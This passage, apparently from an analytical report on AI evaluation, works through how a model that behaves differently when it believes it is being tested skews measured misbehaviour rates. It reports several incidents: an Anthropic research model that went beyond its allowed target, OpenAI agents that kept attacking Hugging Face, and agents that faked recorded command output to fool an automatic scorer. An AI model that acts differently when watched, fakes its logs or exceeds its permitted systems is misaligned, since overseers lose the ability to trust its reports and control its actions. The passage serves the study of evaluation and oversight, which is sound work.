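A model misbehaves at the same rate in testing and in use if its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, or if it is equally likely to take a test or a real job for a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the jobs it thinks are tests and 2% of the jobs it thinks are real. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real jobs for tests, it misbehaves in about 0.3% of tests and about 1.9% of real jobs, a rate more than six times as high.

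Testing can also overstate the average danger. If the model is more reckless when it thinks nothing is real, with p at 2% and q at 0.1%, the rate is about 1.8% in testing and about 0.2% in use. About half of the harm in use comes from the 5% of real jobs that the model mistakes for tests. Anthropic's research model, which stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, fits this pattern better than the opposite one, but a single run is not enough to estimate either rate.

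A developer does not need to know r and s if it can make p and q equal. It could do this with a rule that the model treats every system as real unless the instructions list it as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a prompt with a clear list of this kind would probably have kept Claude from using the internet at all. It also says Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of ideal whatever the model believed about its surroundings, and it plans more training on this. The rule works only if testers write complete lists and a model that cannot reach its listed target stops instead of looking for another.

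Even a model that knows it is being tested can misunderstand the test. The agents at OpenAI kept attacking Hugging Face because of a check that they reasoned about at length but that their scorer did not perform. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which these agents had also faked the recorded output of some of their commands. The fakes it found were small trials that were easy to spot, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not the people reading the logs. A bank that judges a model by its logs would still want logs that the model cannot alter.

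Some failures are also too rare for an ordinary round of testing to catch reliably. Six failures in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. A model in daily use at a large bank could handle more jobs than that in a morning, but at that failure rate, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has only a 35% chance of seeing a failure. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although four of the six failures involved the same scenario, so the chance of missing the problem could be higher.

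### The conditions compared

Unwritten local knowledge meets all three requirements. Abilities that no person has had may also meet them, once people have decided how a model should use those abilities. The other conditions fail at least one requirement, usually because the model could have found out what it needed to know.

| Condition | Little weight in every training stage? | Impossible to look up or infer? | Does the right behaviour differ? | What more training could do |
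|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after the training cutoff | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Teach the model when to search, but not the facts |
| Private or local knowledge in writing | Yes | No, if the model has access | Often | Teach it to check the records |
| Private or local knowledge that nobody wrote down | Yes | Yes, unless the right person is available | Often | Teach it to ask |
| Tasks far longer than training episodes | Probably, for tasks of many days | Partly | Yes, when persistence stops paying | Close much of the gap, at a high cost in computing |
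| Large groups of agents | In post-training, probably | Partly, since an agent sees only some of the group | Yes, when messages carry no authority | Teach distrust of unauthorised instructions, but do less about effects that need hundreds of agents |
| Abilities that no person has had | Yes, apart from loose comparisons | Yes | Often unknown | Little until people agree on what to reward |
| Live consequences | In reinforcement learning, but not in pretraining | Usually not, but models can misjudge it | Yes, where nobody can undo an action | Close part of the gap with simulated losses and clear limits on what the model may touch |
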